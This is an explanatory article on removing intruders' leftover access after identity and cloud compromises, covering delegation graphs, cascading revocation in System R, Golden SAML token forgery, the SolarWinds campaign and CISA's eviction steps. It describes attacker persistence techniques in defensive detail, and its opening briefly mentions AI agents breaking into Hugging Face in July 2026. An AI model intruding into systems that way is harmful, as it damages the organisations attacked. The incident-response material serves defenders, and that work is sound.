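# Removing intruders' remaining access after identity and cloud compromises

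## How access is granted, passed on and taken back

An organisation's identity system controls who can sign in and what each person or program can do afterwards. An intruder who takes control of it can do what its administrators can, such as create accounts, issue keys and give programs permission to read data. Those accounts, keys and permissions keep working after the organisation has closed the intruder's original way in. Security staff call this leftover access persistence. Removing all of an intruder's access is called eradication, though CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, calls it eviction. The SolarWinds intrusions of 2020 made the problem widely known, and it took an unfamiliar form in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

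Eradication comes between containment and recovery. Containment limits the damage while the intruder is still inside, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network. During recovery, defenders restore systems to normal service and watch for signs that the intruder has returned. Blocking an account contains whoever was misusing it, but doesn't remove access that the account had already passed on to other accounts, keys or programs. Most of the difficulty is in removing that access.

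### An application that reads mail

An administrator at a company that keeps its e-mail in Microsoft's cloud might set up a program to archive all of it overnight. Her account is the record that represents her in the company's tenant, the section of the cloud service that belongs to that organisation. When she signs in, an identity provider checks her password and anything else it requires, then issues a token, a string that other systems accept as proof of who she is. The mail service never receives her password. It accepts the token because the identity provider has signed it with a signing key, a secret that only the provider should have. The mail service can check the signature without having the key. Anyone who steals the key can therefore make tokens that pass the check, as the SolarWinds intruders did with the technique known as Golden SAML.

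Many companies run their own identity provider and have the cloud accept sign-ins it has verified. This arrangement, called federation, saves staff a second password, but it also lets an intruder who steals a key from the company's own servers get into its cloud accounts.

The administrator next registers the archiving program with Entra ID, Microsoft's cloud identity provider. According to Microsoft, registration creates two records, an application object and a service principal. The application object is a template for the program that applies in every tenant, though it stays in the tenant where the program was registered. The service principal is the program's identity within a single tenant and determines what the program can access there. The administrator can then add a secret or a certificate, which the program will later use to prove its identity.

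The archiver can't read any data until it has a consent grant, the recorded permission that lets an application reach particular data. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of permission. A delegated permission lets a program act for a signed-in user and reach only what that user can reach. Users can consent to this kind of access to their own data. An application permission works with nobody signed in and generally needs an administrator's consent. A program that holds one for reading files can read any file in the tenant. The archiver runs at night with no user signed in, so it needs an application permission, and the administrator approves one.

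Every night the program presents its secret to the identity provider and receives an access token, a short-lived credential that the mail service accepts as proof of permission. Microsoft training material compares the token to a cinema ticket, because whoever carries it gets in without proving who they are. Programs that act for a user often also get a longer-lived refresh token, which they exchange for new access tokens so that the user doesn't have to keep signing in. A program that uses tokens to access data, and never handles a user's password, is called an OAuth application, after the standard that governs the exchange.

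### The delegation graph

A delegation graph shows what an intruder can reach from any one of these accounts or credentials. Each is drawn as a point, with an arrow from u to v whenever the holder of u can create or obtain v. The archiver's graph has five points if one of the archived e-mails contains a database password.

| Point in the graph | What its holder can create or obtain |
|---|---|
| Administrator's account | The service principal and the secret |
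| Secret | The service principal, by signing in as the program |
| Service principal with its consent grant | An access token |
| Access token | The database password, by reading the mail |
| Database password | Nothing further in this example |

Suppose an intruder gets into the administrator's account, uses it to add a secret to the archiver, and keeps a copy. The company notices and deletes the account, which removes one point and the two arrows that leave it. The path from the secret through the service principal to the access token remains, so the intruder keeps reading everyone's mail.

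Deleting the administrator's account does not end the application's access, because the application holds the permission directly. According to Microsoft, when an administrator approves an application permission, "this grant isn't done on behalf of any specific user". With a delegated permission, disabling sign-in for an affected user does stop the application from reaching that user's data, according to Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants*, a guide to removing malicious applications. Resetting the user's password or requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in does not.

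Complete eradication has an exact definition in terms of the graph. H is everything the intruder held at any time, and R(H) is H plus everything reachable from it by following any number of arrows. Eradication is complete if everything in R(H) that exists has stopped working and the intruder could not recreate any of it during the removal.

The condition on recreation is easy to overlook. If the company deletes the archiver while the intruder still has the administrator's account, the intruder can register another application. Responders can avoid this by working from the top of the graph down, first disabling the account so that it can't create anything new, then removing what it created. But that order exists only if the graph has no loops. If the archiver's service principal can also create administrator accounts, there is a loop, because the account can restore the application and the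 application can restore an account. Responders then have to stop both at once, or freeze both from an account the intruder can't reach and remove them afterwards. Containment helps eradication mainly by preventing intruders from recreating access while responders remove it.

R(H) is also a set of possibilities, and it can be far larger than the set of things the intruder used. Logs help to narrow it. Microsoft warns that intruders can remain undetected in identity systems for months or years, and it advises organisations to keep important logs for a long time so that responders can complete an eviction. Where the logs end, responders must either trust a credential they know nothing about or invalidate it and accept the disruption.

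*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992) built a theory of this kind of reasoning about authority on a relation in which one party "speaks for" another. The theory derives a party's authority from whom else that party can speak for. Database researchers had already found a way to take authority back in 1976.

### Revocation that follows the grants

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the authorization scheme of System R, a database IBM was then developing. Whoever creates a table has full rights to it. The creator can grant other users specific rights, such as reading the table or deleting rows, and can attach a "grant option" that lets the recipient pass the right on. The grants form a graph that starts from the creator.

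Their rule is that revoking a grant must leave the system in the state it would have reached without that grant. So if A grants a right to X, X passes it to Y and A then revokes the grant to X, Y loses the right too. This is cascading revocation, which also removes any grants that depended on the revoked one.

When A revokes a right it granted to X, X may still hold the same right from B, independently of A, and some of the grants X made should then stand. A grant should survive if some path leads from it back to the table's creator without passing through A. Checking only that X still holds the right from somebody fails when grants run in a circle. If X grants to Y and Y grants back to X, each still has a source after A's revocation, although neither has any remaining link to the creator. Two colluding users could make themselves impossible to remove this way.

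Tracing every path would be laborious, so Griffiths and Wade put a timestamp on each grant, a number that increases from one grant to the next. After a revocation, the system finds the earliest remaining grant that gave X the right with the grant option. It revokes every grant of that right that X made before that grant, then repeats the procedure for each recipient. A grant survives only if it has a source older than itself. In the circle, Y granted the right back to X after X granted it to Y, so Y's grant can't support X's, and the system revokes both.

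The paper's worked example uses a table called EMPLOYEE, and all grants to X carry the grant option. The numbers are the times when one user granted each right to another.

| Grant | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to X | 15 | 15 | none |
| B to X | 20 | none | 20 |
| X to Y | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| C to X | 30 | none | 30 |

At time 35, B revokes everything B gave X. X keeps the right to delete because C also granted it, at time 30. But X passed that right to Y at time 25, when X held it only from B, so Y loses it. Y keeps the rights to read and insert, because A had given X both at time 15.

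The scheme had a flaw, which Ronald Fagin corrected in 1978. System R kept at most one record of each type for a given right between any two users, and if someone made the same grant twice, it kept the earlier time. Suppose A grants a right to X at time 5, and X passes it to Y at time 10. B grants the same right to X at time 20, and X grants it to Y again at time 30, but the system discards the repeat. When A revokes its grant, X's earliest remaining source dates from time 20, so the system removes X's time 10 grant to Y. Y loses the right, although the discarded time 30 grant should have preserved it. Fagin's version keeps several records between the same two users, so Y keeps the right. The original error was on the cautious side because it removed access that someone should have had, but it occurred without any intruder in the system.

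Later databases kept the grant and revoke commands essentially unchanged, according to *The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a set of lecture slides from Purdue University. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) illustrates a drawback of cascading revocation with the example of an employee who is promoted. If the rights of the old job are revoked with a cascade, everything the employee had granted to colleagues is revoked too. Those grants then have to be reissued, and programs that relied on them stop working. The paper therefore proposes revocation without cascade, in which the grants remain and the revoker becomes their recorded grantor.

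That suits a promotion, but after an intrusion it would be a bad mistake because it would put a legitimate name on the intruder's grants. The same paper introduced a negative authorization, which suspends a user's rights without deleting them and is easy for the grantor to lift. The suspension does not extend to rights the user passed on earlier. To suspend those too, an administrator has to block each recipient separately, so a negative authorization has the same weakness as deleting the administrator's account in the mail example.

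### What the catalogue does not record

Cascading revocation works in System R because one catalogue records every grant, including who gave it and when. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (2014), a later formal treatment, makes this assumption explicit by holding all the system's authorizations in a single specification. Identity compromises typically involve stolen identities and copied secrets, but Griffiths and Wade assumed that no user had borrowed, forged or stolen another's identity, and they did not try to stop authorised users from copying data to people who shouldn't have it.

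When an intruder copies the archiver's existing secret, nobody grants a new permission, so the tenant's list of applications and permissions does not change. If someone suspects the theft, the company can rotate the secret, which means replacing it and making the old one invalid. The database password in the archived mail is harder to deal with because Entra ID has no record of it. The intruder can still use that password after the company deletes the archiver, its secret and its tokens. Only someone who knows what was in the mail can trace the intruder's access to the database.

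The condition also fails when separate organisations are involved. In an example from Microsoft, one company develops a personnel application and two others use it. Each customer has its own service principal for the application, with the permissions that its own administrator approved. If the developer deletes the application object, the service principal in the developer's tenant is deleted too. The customers' service principals and the consent grants attached to them remain, because they are records in the customers' own catalogues. All three companies must act to complete the clean-up, because the developer has no authority to delete anything in the customers' tenants.

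Even a single company rarely has one catalogue of access. Microsoft cautions that consent is only one of the ways a program can get access in its cloud. Entra's built-in roles are another, and the Azure platform, the Exchange mail service and Teams each have their own permission systems. Microsoft also says that the entry for a consent takes between 30 minutes and 24 hours to appear in a search of the audit log, so an intruder who is still active can create a new grant and use it well before responders can see it there.

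Standards bodies have also designed cascading revocation, with limits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how a program tells the server that issued a token that the token is no longer needed. The server then invalidates that token and, where applicable, others based on the same grant. This is close to what Griffiths and Wade did, but it covers only one server's tokens. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft and not yet a standard, proposes a way to request that a server revoke all of a user's tokens. The server must revoke the user's active refresh tokens and should also invalidate the access tokens. Each request names a user, so it is hard to see how one could revoke a permission like the archiver's, which belongs to no user.

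Revocation may not take effect immediately. This was already true in the System R database, which checked a user's rights to a table once per transaction, so a revocation partway through had no effect until the transaction ended. Access tokens cause a similar delay, since a service may keep accepting a token until it expires.

### The arithmetic of a complete search

Where no catalogue is complete, responders have to search, and they need lists to search through. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, published by the US standards institute NIST, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) recommend keeping current, automatically updated inventories of hardware, software and services, including those of suppliers. They also include identities and credentials among the things an organisation manages, but that entry does not recommend keeping an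 inventory of them, which is the list responders would most want in an identity compromise.

Suppose they have it anyway, and it contains 5,000 items: accounts, secrets, consent grants, tokens. For each item somebody must decide whether the intruder could have reached it and, if so, invalidate it. Say that each item has a 0.999 probability of correct handling, which is very good for tired people working at speed. If errors are independent of one another, the probability that all 5,000 come out right is

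0.999^5000 ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.7 percent. The expected number of mistakes is five. To have a 99 percent chance of a flawless search, the responders would have to get the error rate down to about one in 500,000.

The assumption that mistakes are independent is probably false. Mistakes in this work tend to come in groups, because one faulty script skips every item of a certain type or because nobody thought of that type. For the same average error rate, grouping raises the chance of a flawless search above 0.7 percent, but a search that fails misses many items together.

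The figure is also the chance of a perfect search, but an eviction can succeed without one, because a mistake on an item the intruder never touched does no harm. If the intruder holds just 20 of the 5,000 items, the responders have about a 98 percent chance of handling all 20 correctly. If the intruder has copied a whole store of 5,000 secrets, the chance is again 0.7 percent. Responders often can't tell which case they face. In theory, a second search by different people with different methods helps a great deal, while running the same script again does not. If the second search's mistakes are independent of the first's, the two together miss only one item in a million, and the chance of missing nothing rises to about 99.5 percent.

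Another option is to act on something that many credentials depend on. Suppose the 5,000 items are all tokens that one identity provider signed with the same key. If the company replaces the key and every service stops trusting the old one, all 5,000 tokens fail the signature check. So does any token the intruder forged, even if it appears on no list. If replacing the key is as reliable as handling a single item was, the chance of success is 99.9 percent. In practice, each service has to drop the old key, so the company still has to find those services, which is a smaller search. With 40 services and the same reliability for each, the chance is about 96 percent.

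Replacing the signing key forces legitimate users to sign in again. It also invalidates only the credentials that depended on the old key. Anyone with a copy of the archiver's secret can still present it to the identity provider and receive a token signed with the new key. The database password also still works. If the intruder can still read the place where the provider stores its signing key, the new key is compromised as soon as it is stored there.

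## SolarWinds and forged sign-in tokens, 2017 to 2020

*Golden SAML* (Reiner, 2017), published by the security company CyberArk, described the method that the SolarWinds intruders later used to forge sign-in tokens. SAML, or Security Assertion Markup Language, is a standard format for the signed messages that an identity provider uses to confirm a user's identity to other services. "Golden" refers to the golden ticket, an older forgery of the same kind that works inside a company's own Windows network.

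### A sign-in without the identity provider

Golden SAML replaces one stage of a federated sign-in, the one in which the identity provider writes and signs the token.

| Stage | Normal sign-in | Sign-in with a forged token |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user opens a service, which sends the browser to the company's identity provider | The intruder does not contact the identity provider |
| Proof | The identity provider checks the password and any second factor, and can log the attempt | Nobody checks anything, so the identity provider has nothing to log |
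| Token | The identity provider names the user in a token and signs it | The intruder names any user in a token and signs it with a copy of the key |
| Acceptance | The service checks the token and lets the user in | The service makes the same checks and lets the intruder in |

The usual remedies fail because of what Microsoft 365 checks at the last stage. *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452*, a January 2021 white paper from the incident response firm Mandiant, lists the checks. (UNC2452 was Mandiant's label for the SolarWinds intruders.) The token's signature must be valid and come from a known key. The token must be well formed and unexpired, its issuer must be one that Microsoft 365 expects, and an identifier in it must match a user in the tenant. Microsoft 365 then applies any conditional access policies, which are rules such as a requirement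 to sign in from a particular network.

None of these checks involves the user's password, which the identity provider verifies before it signs a token. A forger who holds the key can skip that step, so resetting every password in the company does not change which tokens the service will accept. A second factor does not stop the forger either. When a user completes the extra check, the identity provider records this in the token, and a forger can add the same record. The forger also needs a user identifier, but any signed-in user can look up everyone else's. An intruder who has copied the key and the identifiers once can sign in as anybody in the organisation.

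Conditional access looks more promising, since a forger cannot simply write a network address into the token. Mandiant recommended restricting administrators to known addresses. But Mathew (2026), also writing for Mandiant, lists conditional access among the controls that Golden SAML bypasses.

Revoking the tokens that an identity provider has issued does not stop forged ones, because the provider never issued them. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials*, an entry in a catalogue of intruders' techniques, distinguishes forgery from token theft on this basis. Short lifetimes also do little, because anyone who holds the signing key can replace an expired token with a new one. Reiner found that Amazon's cloud rejected any SAML response generated more than five minutes earlier, whatever expiry date the forger had given it, but a forger with the key could still generate another.

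The lifetime of the key does matter. Reiner listed the lack of automatic renewal among the attacker's advantages and advised companies to replace the key periodically. According to Mandiant, Microsoft's federation software by default generates its own certificate, valid for one year, and replaces it automatically. Even with that default, an intruder who copies the key soon after a replacement can use it for most of a year.

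Reiner did not consider Golden SAML a vulnerability in SAML or in any company's product, because the attacker must already have privileged access to get the key. The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) takes the same view and locates the weakness in the trust that cloud services place in the customer's own sign-in servers. That is a fair argument about how an intruder gets in, and it explains why no software update removed the problem. But the copied key still works after a company has taken away the intruder's privileged access.

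Intruders were forging sign-in tokens well before the SolarWinds case became public. Schneier's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* reproduces the summary of an NSA advisory that dates the technique to 2017 or earlier. On 7 December 2020, NSA also reported that intruders were exploiting a flaw in VMware's identity products to forge the same kind of token. Cloud providers depend on signing keys too, and in 2023 an intruder used one stolen from Microsoft.

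### The Orion update and the other ways in

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. The intruders inserted malicious code into one of Orion's components, and SolarWinds distributed the altered component with its genuine signature. Orion was a good target because administrators commonly give it wide privileges over the systems it monitors. In the delegation graph, an Orion server has arrows to a large share of an organisation's most powerful accounts.

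CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector*, an alert first issued in December 2020 and revised until April 2021, dates the intrusions to March 2020 or earlier. The intruders had gone unnoticed for about nine months when the security company FireEye disclosed the campaign that December. On 13 December CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion machines. In April 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

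According to CISA's alert, the intruders exploited only some of the organisations that installed the altered software, though the alert does not give the number in either group. Once installed, the malicious code contacted an internet address specific to the victim. The intruders could then choose which victims to pursue by replying with a new address where the code would get further instructions. An organisation that found only the first contact in its records therefore had the malicious code but had not necessarily been exploited.

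CISA sorted networks with Orion into three categories on this basis. Networks in the first had never contained the malicious code. Those in the second had contained it, but a forensic examination had found nothing beyond the first contact. Those in the third showed signs of further activity, and CISA told those organisations to assume that the intruders had compromised the whole environment. CISA also put a network in the third category if the first contacts had stopped suddenly before 14 December without any action by the defenders.

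By 15 December, several companies had jointly redirected the first-contact domain to an address that Microsoft blocked. This disabled every copy of the code still waiting for a reply. CISA expected the infection to continue where the intruders had already moved a victim to another address.

Removing Orion did not guarantee that the intruders were gone either, because they had other ways in. CISA found cases where they got in by guessing passwords, trying common passwords across many accounts, or using poorly protected administrator credentials that worked over remote access. Investigators found no compromised copy of Orion in some networks with forged-token activity. CISA also cites the security company Volexity, which saw the intruders use a stolen secret to generate a cookie that a webmail service accepted as proof of a completed second-factor check. Golden SAML forgers generate tokens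 in much the same way. CISA's *Remediating Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* warns organisations not to assume they are safe just because they never ran an affected version of Orion.

### Four kinds of access to Microsoft's cloud

In some of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, the intruders moved from the victim's own network into its Microsoft 365 tenant. Mandiant's January 2021 paper describes four techniques for doing this, all of which involve Azure AD (now called Entra ID).

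The intruder keeps a copy of the stolen signing key on a machine that the organisation doesn't control. The tenant does not change, so a review of its accounts, applications and permissions will find nothing wrong.

A defender may have a better chance of detecting the key's theft than its later use. The federation software stores the key encrypted, and the value needed to decrypt it is in the company's account directory, where normally only the federation service should read it. The company can configure the directory to record every read of that value, and an unexpected read is a strong warning.

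Password resets do not stop forged tokens, and replacing the signing key once can also fail. By default, Azure AD keeps a copy of the previous certificate after a replacement and continues to accept tokens signed with the old key. Mandiant therefore told responders to replace the key twice in quick succession. Mathew reported in July 2026 that manual replacement can also leave active signing keys exposed on the server without anyone noticing.

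An intruder who can't get the company's signing key may be able to make the tenant trust a different one. With administrator rights, the intruder can register a new domain that uses an outside identity provider, or add a second signing certificate to an existing domain. Either change lets the intruder sign in as any user, because Azure AD accepts a token from one federated domain for users of every other domain in the tenant.

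The change appears in the tenant's federation settings and is recorded in the audit log. Few organisations change these settings often, so an alert on every change should produce few false alarms. When someone federates a new domain, the log entry includes the address of the new identity provider. When someone alters an existing domain, the entry includes the account responsible and the domain but not the setting that changed, so the defender has to inspect the federation settings.

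Replacing the company's own signing key, even twice, does not remove this access, because the intruder is signing with a different key. Disabling the administrator account that made the change does not remove it either.

Investigators became more definite over time that the SolarWinds intruders had used this technique. Mandiant had seen it in an earlier investigation of activity it suspected was theirs. In January 2021, CISA's alert cited a Microsoft report that the intruders had added federation trusts, and CISA said it believed an intruder had done so in an incident it handled. By May, CISA stated without qualification that the SVR had added or modified trusted domains in some victims' tenants.

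Many organisations gave cloud administrator roles to accounts that were synchronised with accounts on their own network. An intruder who stole the credentials for one of these accounts on the network became an administrator in the cloud. The intruder's remaining access is therefore through a legitimate account, which its owner may still be using every day.

The tenant's settings show nothing unusual, so the defender has to study the account's sign-ins. CISA suggested looking for "impossible travel", in which one user signs in from two places too far apart for the time between them. Staff who connect through a virtual private network can cause false alarms. The intruders often used rented servers in the victim's country, which would make their sign-ins less conspicuous.

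An intruder can keep using the account directly in the cloud after the organisation removes Orion and rebuilds its servers. Changing the password is necessary but not sufficient, and Mandiant made revoking the account's refresh tokens a separate step. It also advised moving administrator roles to accounts that exist only in the cloud. However, it found that someone with the signing key can still forge a token for a cloud-only account if the account carries the identifier that Azure AD uses to match federated users. In that case, Mandiant advised deleting the account and creating it again.

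Mandiant found cases similar to the earlier mail archiver example. The intruders searched victims' tenants for applications that already had permission to read mail or files, then used an administrator's account to add their own secret or certificate. This leaves an extra credential on an application that the organisation knows and needs.

This technique requires no new consent grant, so a search for suspicious consents would miss it. The audit log records the added credential and the account that added it. But if the intruder used Microsoft's web portal, the log shows one of Microsoft's own network addresses, so a search for the intruder's known addresses finds nothing. Sign-ins with the new credential appear in a separate list for service principals. That list shows the network address but not which credential was used, so investigators can't distinguish the intruder's sign-ins from the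 genuine program's using the list alone. In January 2021, these sign-ins were missing from the Unified Audit Log, Microsoft 365's combined record of activity.

Resetting users' passwords and requiring a second factor have no effect here, since the application signs in without a user. Replacing the application's original secret doesn't help either, because the secret the intruder added still works. If the intruder adds a secret to the application's original registration in the developer's tenant, that secret also gives the intruder access to data at other companies that use the application.

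Together, these techniques can form a loop in the delegation graph, because a privileged account can add a federation trust or an application secret, and a forged token can impersonate a privileged account.

### What the logs could establish

Investigators could often tell that an intruder had changed something in the tenant, because Azure AD logged new federation trusts and new application secrets. Forged sign-ins were much harder to find. In principle, investigators could find them by comparing the federated sign-ins recorded in the cloud with the events on the company's own federation server, where a forged sign-in leaves no record. Mandiant judged this comparison impractical for most organisations. A sign-in could take up to 24 hours to appear in Azure AD, and a single one could generate several records in the cloud and several more on the server. The clocks on the two sides might disagree,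 and the records on one side might already be gone. Many servers had no sign-in records to compare, because the federation software did not audit successful and failed sign-ins by default.

CISA's alert instead described signs that a token might be forged. Most organisations' tokens are valid for one hour, so a token valid for 24 hours is suspicious. A token with identical recorded times of issue and use is also suspicious, since real users tend to present a token a few seconds after it is issued. Where an organisation requires a second factor, missing details of that factor are another sign. NSA's advice was similar. Okta's *SAML Certificate Security* (2020), written for the identity provider's customers, summarises it as looking for unexpected trust relationships, tokens that depart from the normal pattern and unusual use of privileged service credentials.

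Some of this advice was difficult to follow in Microsoft's cloud. Mandiant confirmed that the intruders had made tokens with unusually long lifetimes and non-standard contents, but added that Azure AD's sign-in logs did not show those attributes to customers. Victims who depended on these logs could not see the most distinctive traces of forgery, so Mandiant recommended ordinary sign-in analysis, which looks for signs such as unfamiliar devices and impossible travel between sign-in locations.

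It was even harder to establish what the intruders had read. According to CISA, an intruder's access through an application could look like normal access by the mailbox's owner, which Microsoft did not log at every licence level. Mandiant's *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, a later edition of the white paper, identifies the missing record as a log entry made each time someone opens a mail item. Microsoft included this log with its E5 licence and certain add-ons. (APT29 is the Russian group into which Mandiant merged UNC2452 in 2022.) Mandiant considered the log the only effective way to determine whether intruders who read mail through an application had opened a particular mailbox.

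A victim without that log could find a rogue secret on its mail archiver and know that whoever held it could read all the mail, but could not tell which messages the intruder had opened. This matters for removal as well as for counting losses, because the victim may need to replace any credential in the mail, such as the database password in the archiver example.

Even with an E5 licence, an organisation could lose audit coverage. Mandiant saw intruders switch off the advanced audit feature for the users they were targeting, which stopped the recording immediately. Azure AD logged a change to the user's licence, so an attentive defender could notice that something had happened.

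The campaign also lasted longer than the recommended periods for keeping logs. Mandiant recommended keeping mailbox logs for at least 90 days, and CISA recommended 180 days for Orion servers. On the day of CISA's emergency directive, logs kept for those periods would have reached back only to mid-September and mid-June. The intrusions began in the spring, so an organisation that kept logs for only the recommended minimum could have lost the record of the intruder's first months.

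Both organisations published free scripts to help with the search. CISA said its script was neither comprehensive nor exhaustive. Mandiant's listed applications and domains that needed a closer look, but left each organisation's staff to decide whether a given secret was legitimate. That decision often depends on who set something up years ago and why, which a script can't determine.

### Techniques missing from the first list

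A responder who checked for all four techniques in January 2021 could still have missed other kinds of access. Burns, McWhirt and colleagues (2021) added dated notes to the post that introduced Mandiant's white paper as they learned of more.

In March 2021, Burns and colleagues reported that intruders were changing the permissions on individual mail folders so that any user in the tenant could read them. They noted that defenders did not usually monitor these permissions. Even if responders replace every credential the intruder is known to hold, the intruder can read the open folders again after obtaining any employee's password.

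In October Mandiant added two more techniques. One used an Exchange role that lets its holder act as the owner of any mailbox. Exchange records this activity under the owner's name and doesn't mark it as impersonation, although the audit log does show when someone assigns the role. The other technique worked through companies that administer Microsoft's cloud for customers. An intruder who compromised such a provider could use one of its accounts to enter its customers' tenants as an administrator. By the 2022 edition the list had grown to eight techniques, counting the disabling of audit logs.

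The SolarWinds group may not have carried out all of this activity, since Mandiant attributed the newer techniques more loosely to "targeted threat actors", at least at first. The attribution hardly matters to a responder, because a search based on the January list did not cover folder permissions, however carefully it was done.

CISA also found that the intruders targeted the mailboxes of IT and incident response staff, which were likely to contain plans for removing them, and it told organisations to discuss those plans over separate channels. By January 2021 it had concluded that repairing individual accounts and servers would probably not remove an intruder who had forged tokens or obtained administrator credentials. It told organisations in that position to treat their entire identity system as compromised and rebuild it.

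## The eviction procedure and its limits, 2021 to 2022

On 14 May 2021 CISA published *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021), which gave instructions for the kind of rebuild it had been recommending since January. CISA wrote it for federal agencies that had run an altered version of Orion and found signs of further activity, but encouraged companies and state governments to use it too. The guidance divided the work into pre-eviction, eviction and post-eviction, and told agencies to follow the steps in order. They would have to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. CISA listed the tasks but left each agency to work out how to do them.

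Every agency with signs of further activity had to complete the first phase. Agencies that found more intruder activity while doing so also had to complete the other two phases. The deadline was 16 July 2021, or 90 days after discovery for activity found later.

### Preparing the network

An agency first had to determine how much of its network was affected. CISA counted a network as affected if any of its machines shared a trust relationship, or even one account credential, with an affected copy of Orion. Agencies had to identify every identity provider they used and the systems that accepted its sign-ins. They also had to list the credentials stored or used on the Orion server. CISA suggested tracing which systems those credentials had accessed, which means following the delegation graph's arrows outward from Orion as far as the logs allow.

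CISA required any agency that could not confirm that all its credential activity was harmless to proceed as if the intruder held the most powerful administrator credentials on the Orion server.

Before the eviction, agencies recorded the setting that matches each account on their own network to its counterpart in the cloud, because they would later cut that link and need to restore it. They closed firewall openings that nobody could justify and collected more data from individual machines. During the eviction, they had to keep staff computers on as much as possible, since a computer that is off does not receive changes to the directory. Many of those computers were in people's homes in 2021, and CISA suggested confining them to small separate networks until someone had checked that they were up to date.

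The intruder might still be watching at this stage, so CISA repeated its instruction to keep all plans off the compromised systems.

### The order of removal

The eviction itself starts with disconnecting the network from the internet. CISA did not explain the order of every step, but the delegation graph shows why this one comes first. An intruder who cannot reach the network cannot create a new account when responders remove one, so responders can work through a loop in the graph one item at a time. CISA allowed agencies to leave clean machines online if they could identify every compromised computer and identity. This was hard because an intruder using stolen credentials looks much like an ordinary employee.

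Disconnecting an agency's network does not disconnect its Microsoft 365 tenant, which runs in Microsoft's data centres. CISA put the cloud clean-up ninth of eleven steps, so an intruder with a forged token or an application secret could presumably keep using the tenant during the first eight. One reason to accept this risk is that if the agency cleaned the cloud first, an intruder who still controlled its federation server could forge a new token and get back in.

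In the second step, agencies reset the master account of the network's sign-in system twice. While the resets take effect, they remove the malware they have already found. They wait for the resets to finish before restarting routers and other network devices, because CISA warned that a restart could interrupt the process. They also check the devices' software against known good copies from the manufacturer and cancel any second-factor registration that nobody can account for.

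Agencies next wipe and reinstall any machine the intruder altered, though they may not need to rebuild one where the intruder only read data. CISA told them to treat every credential found on a compromised machine as at risk, and every system later accessed from the corresponding accounts as compromised. One machine can therefore implicate many others. Agencies then give administrators separate accounts for separate tasks, and workstations used only for administration.

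Agencies replace the remaining secrets only after this, because malware on a machine that nobody has rebuilt could record a new password as someone types it and send it out once the network is back online. These secrets include the passwords for every user and service account in the directory, the local administrator account on each Windows machine, and the recovery accounts on the directory servers. They also include the keys that protect network devices, the credentials for privileged accounts on systems outside the directory, and the password hashes that Windows stores for staff who sign in with smart cards. A hash is a scrambled value that an intruder can use to sign in without unscrambling it.

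The agency then separates its cloud tenant from its own network, removes unauthorised federation trusts and creates administrators whose accounts exist only in the cloud. It revokes all existing Microsoft 365 tokens after securing the privileged accounts, because an intruder who still controlled an administrator account could obtain new ones. But CISA listed the repair of compromised applications after the token revocation, so until that repair an intruder could still obtain new tokens with any secret they had added to an application.

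CISA advised agencies to avoid federation whenever possible and reported that Microsoft recommended cutting federation trusts between customers' own networks and the cloud. An organisation that does this no longer has a signing key on its own servers for an intruder to steal.

In the last two steps, agencies restart every server and workstation and check that they have completed each task on each system. They also temporarily reduce the maximum age of the computers' own directory passwords from 30 days to two or three. Any machine with unfinished tasks stays off the network.

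Each affected agency's leaders decided whether to reconnect. CISA asked staff to report which actions they had completed, which remained, and how much risk was left, including risk they could only assume. New discoveries might add tasks. Agencies then had 60 days to tighten control of their administrator accounts, and CISA told them to keep watching closely because these intruders had shown "extreme patience". CISA did not promise complete removal. In *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, Goldstein, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said the aim was to "reduce the likelihood" that an intruder kept a foothold.

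### Two secrets that need replacing twice

Windows networks use a sign-in system called Kerberos. When someone signs in, a domain controller (one of the servers that hold the organisation's directory of accounts) issues a ticket, which the user's computer exchanges for access to particular services. Domain controllers encrypt these tickets with a key derived from the password of krbtgt, a built-in account that nobody uses to sign in. An intruder who has copied this key can forge a ticket for any user. The forged ticket is called a golden ticket, and Golden SAML is named after it.

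The directory stores two krbtgt passwords, the current one and the previous one. Domain controllers accept tickets made with either, so staff who have already signed in can keep working after a reset. After the first reset, the stolen key becomes the previous key and still works, so a second reset is needed to remove it from the history.

Replacing federation signing keys twice, as Mandiant recommended, works in much the same way. According to *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates*, Microsoft's guide for its federation software, the first new certificate immediately replaces the one in use, and the second makes Entra ID discard the information it had kept about the old one.

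| Stage | Kerberos keys that domain controllers accept | Signing certificates that Entra ID may accept |
|---|---|---|
| Before replacement | The stolen key and the one before it | The stolen key's certificate and any earlier one it remembers |
| After one replacement | The first new key and the stolen key | The first new certificate and the stolen key's certificate |
| After two replacements | The two new keys | The two new certificates |

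Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires 10 hours between the two Kerberos resets because tickets last up to 10 hours by default. An organisation that has changed the ticket lifetime must wait longer than the value it set. With the default lifetime, if an employee receives a ticket at 8:59 and the administrators carry out the first reset at 9:00, her ticket is valid until 18:59. A second reset at noon would invalidate it immediately. By 19:00, every genuine ticket made with the old password has expired, and only forged tickets still depend on that password.

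CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025), an entry in its collection of eviction measures, gives another reason for the same wait. The first new password has to reach every domain controller before the second reset, which takes time in a large network.

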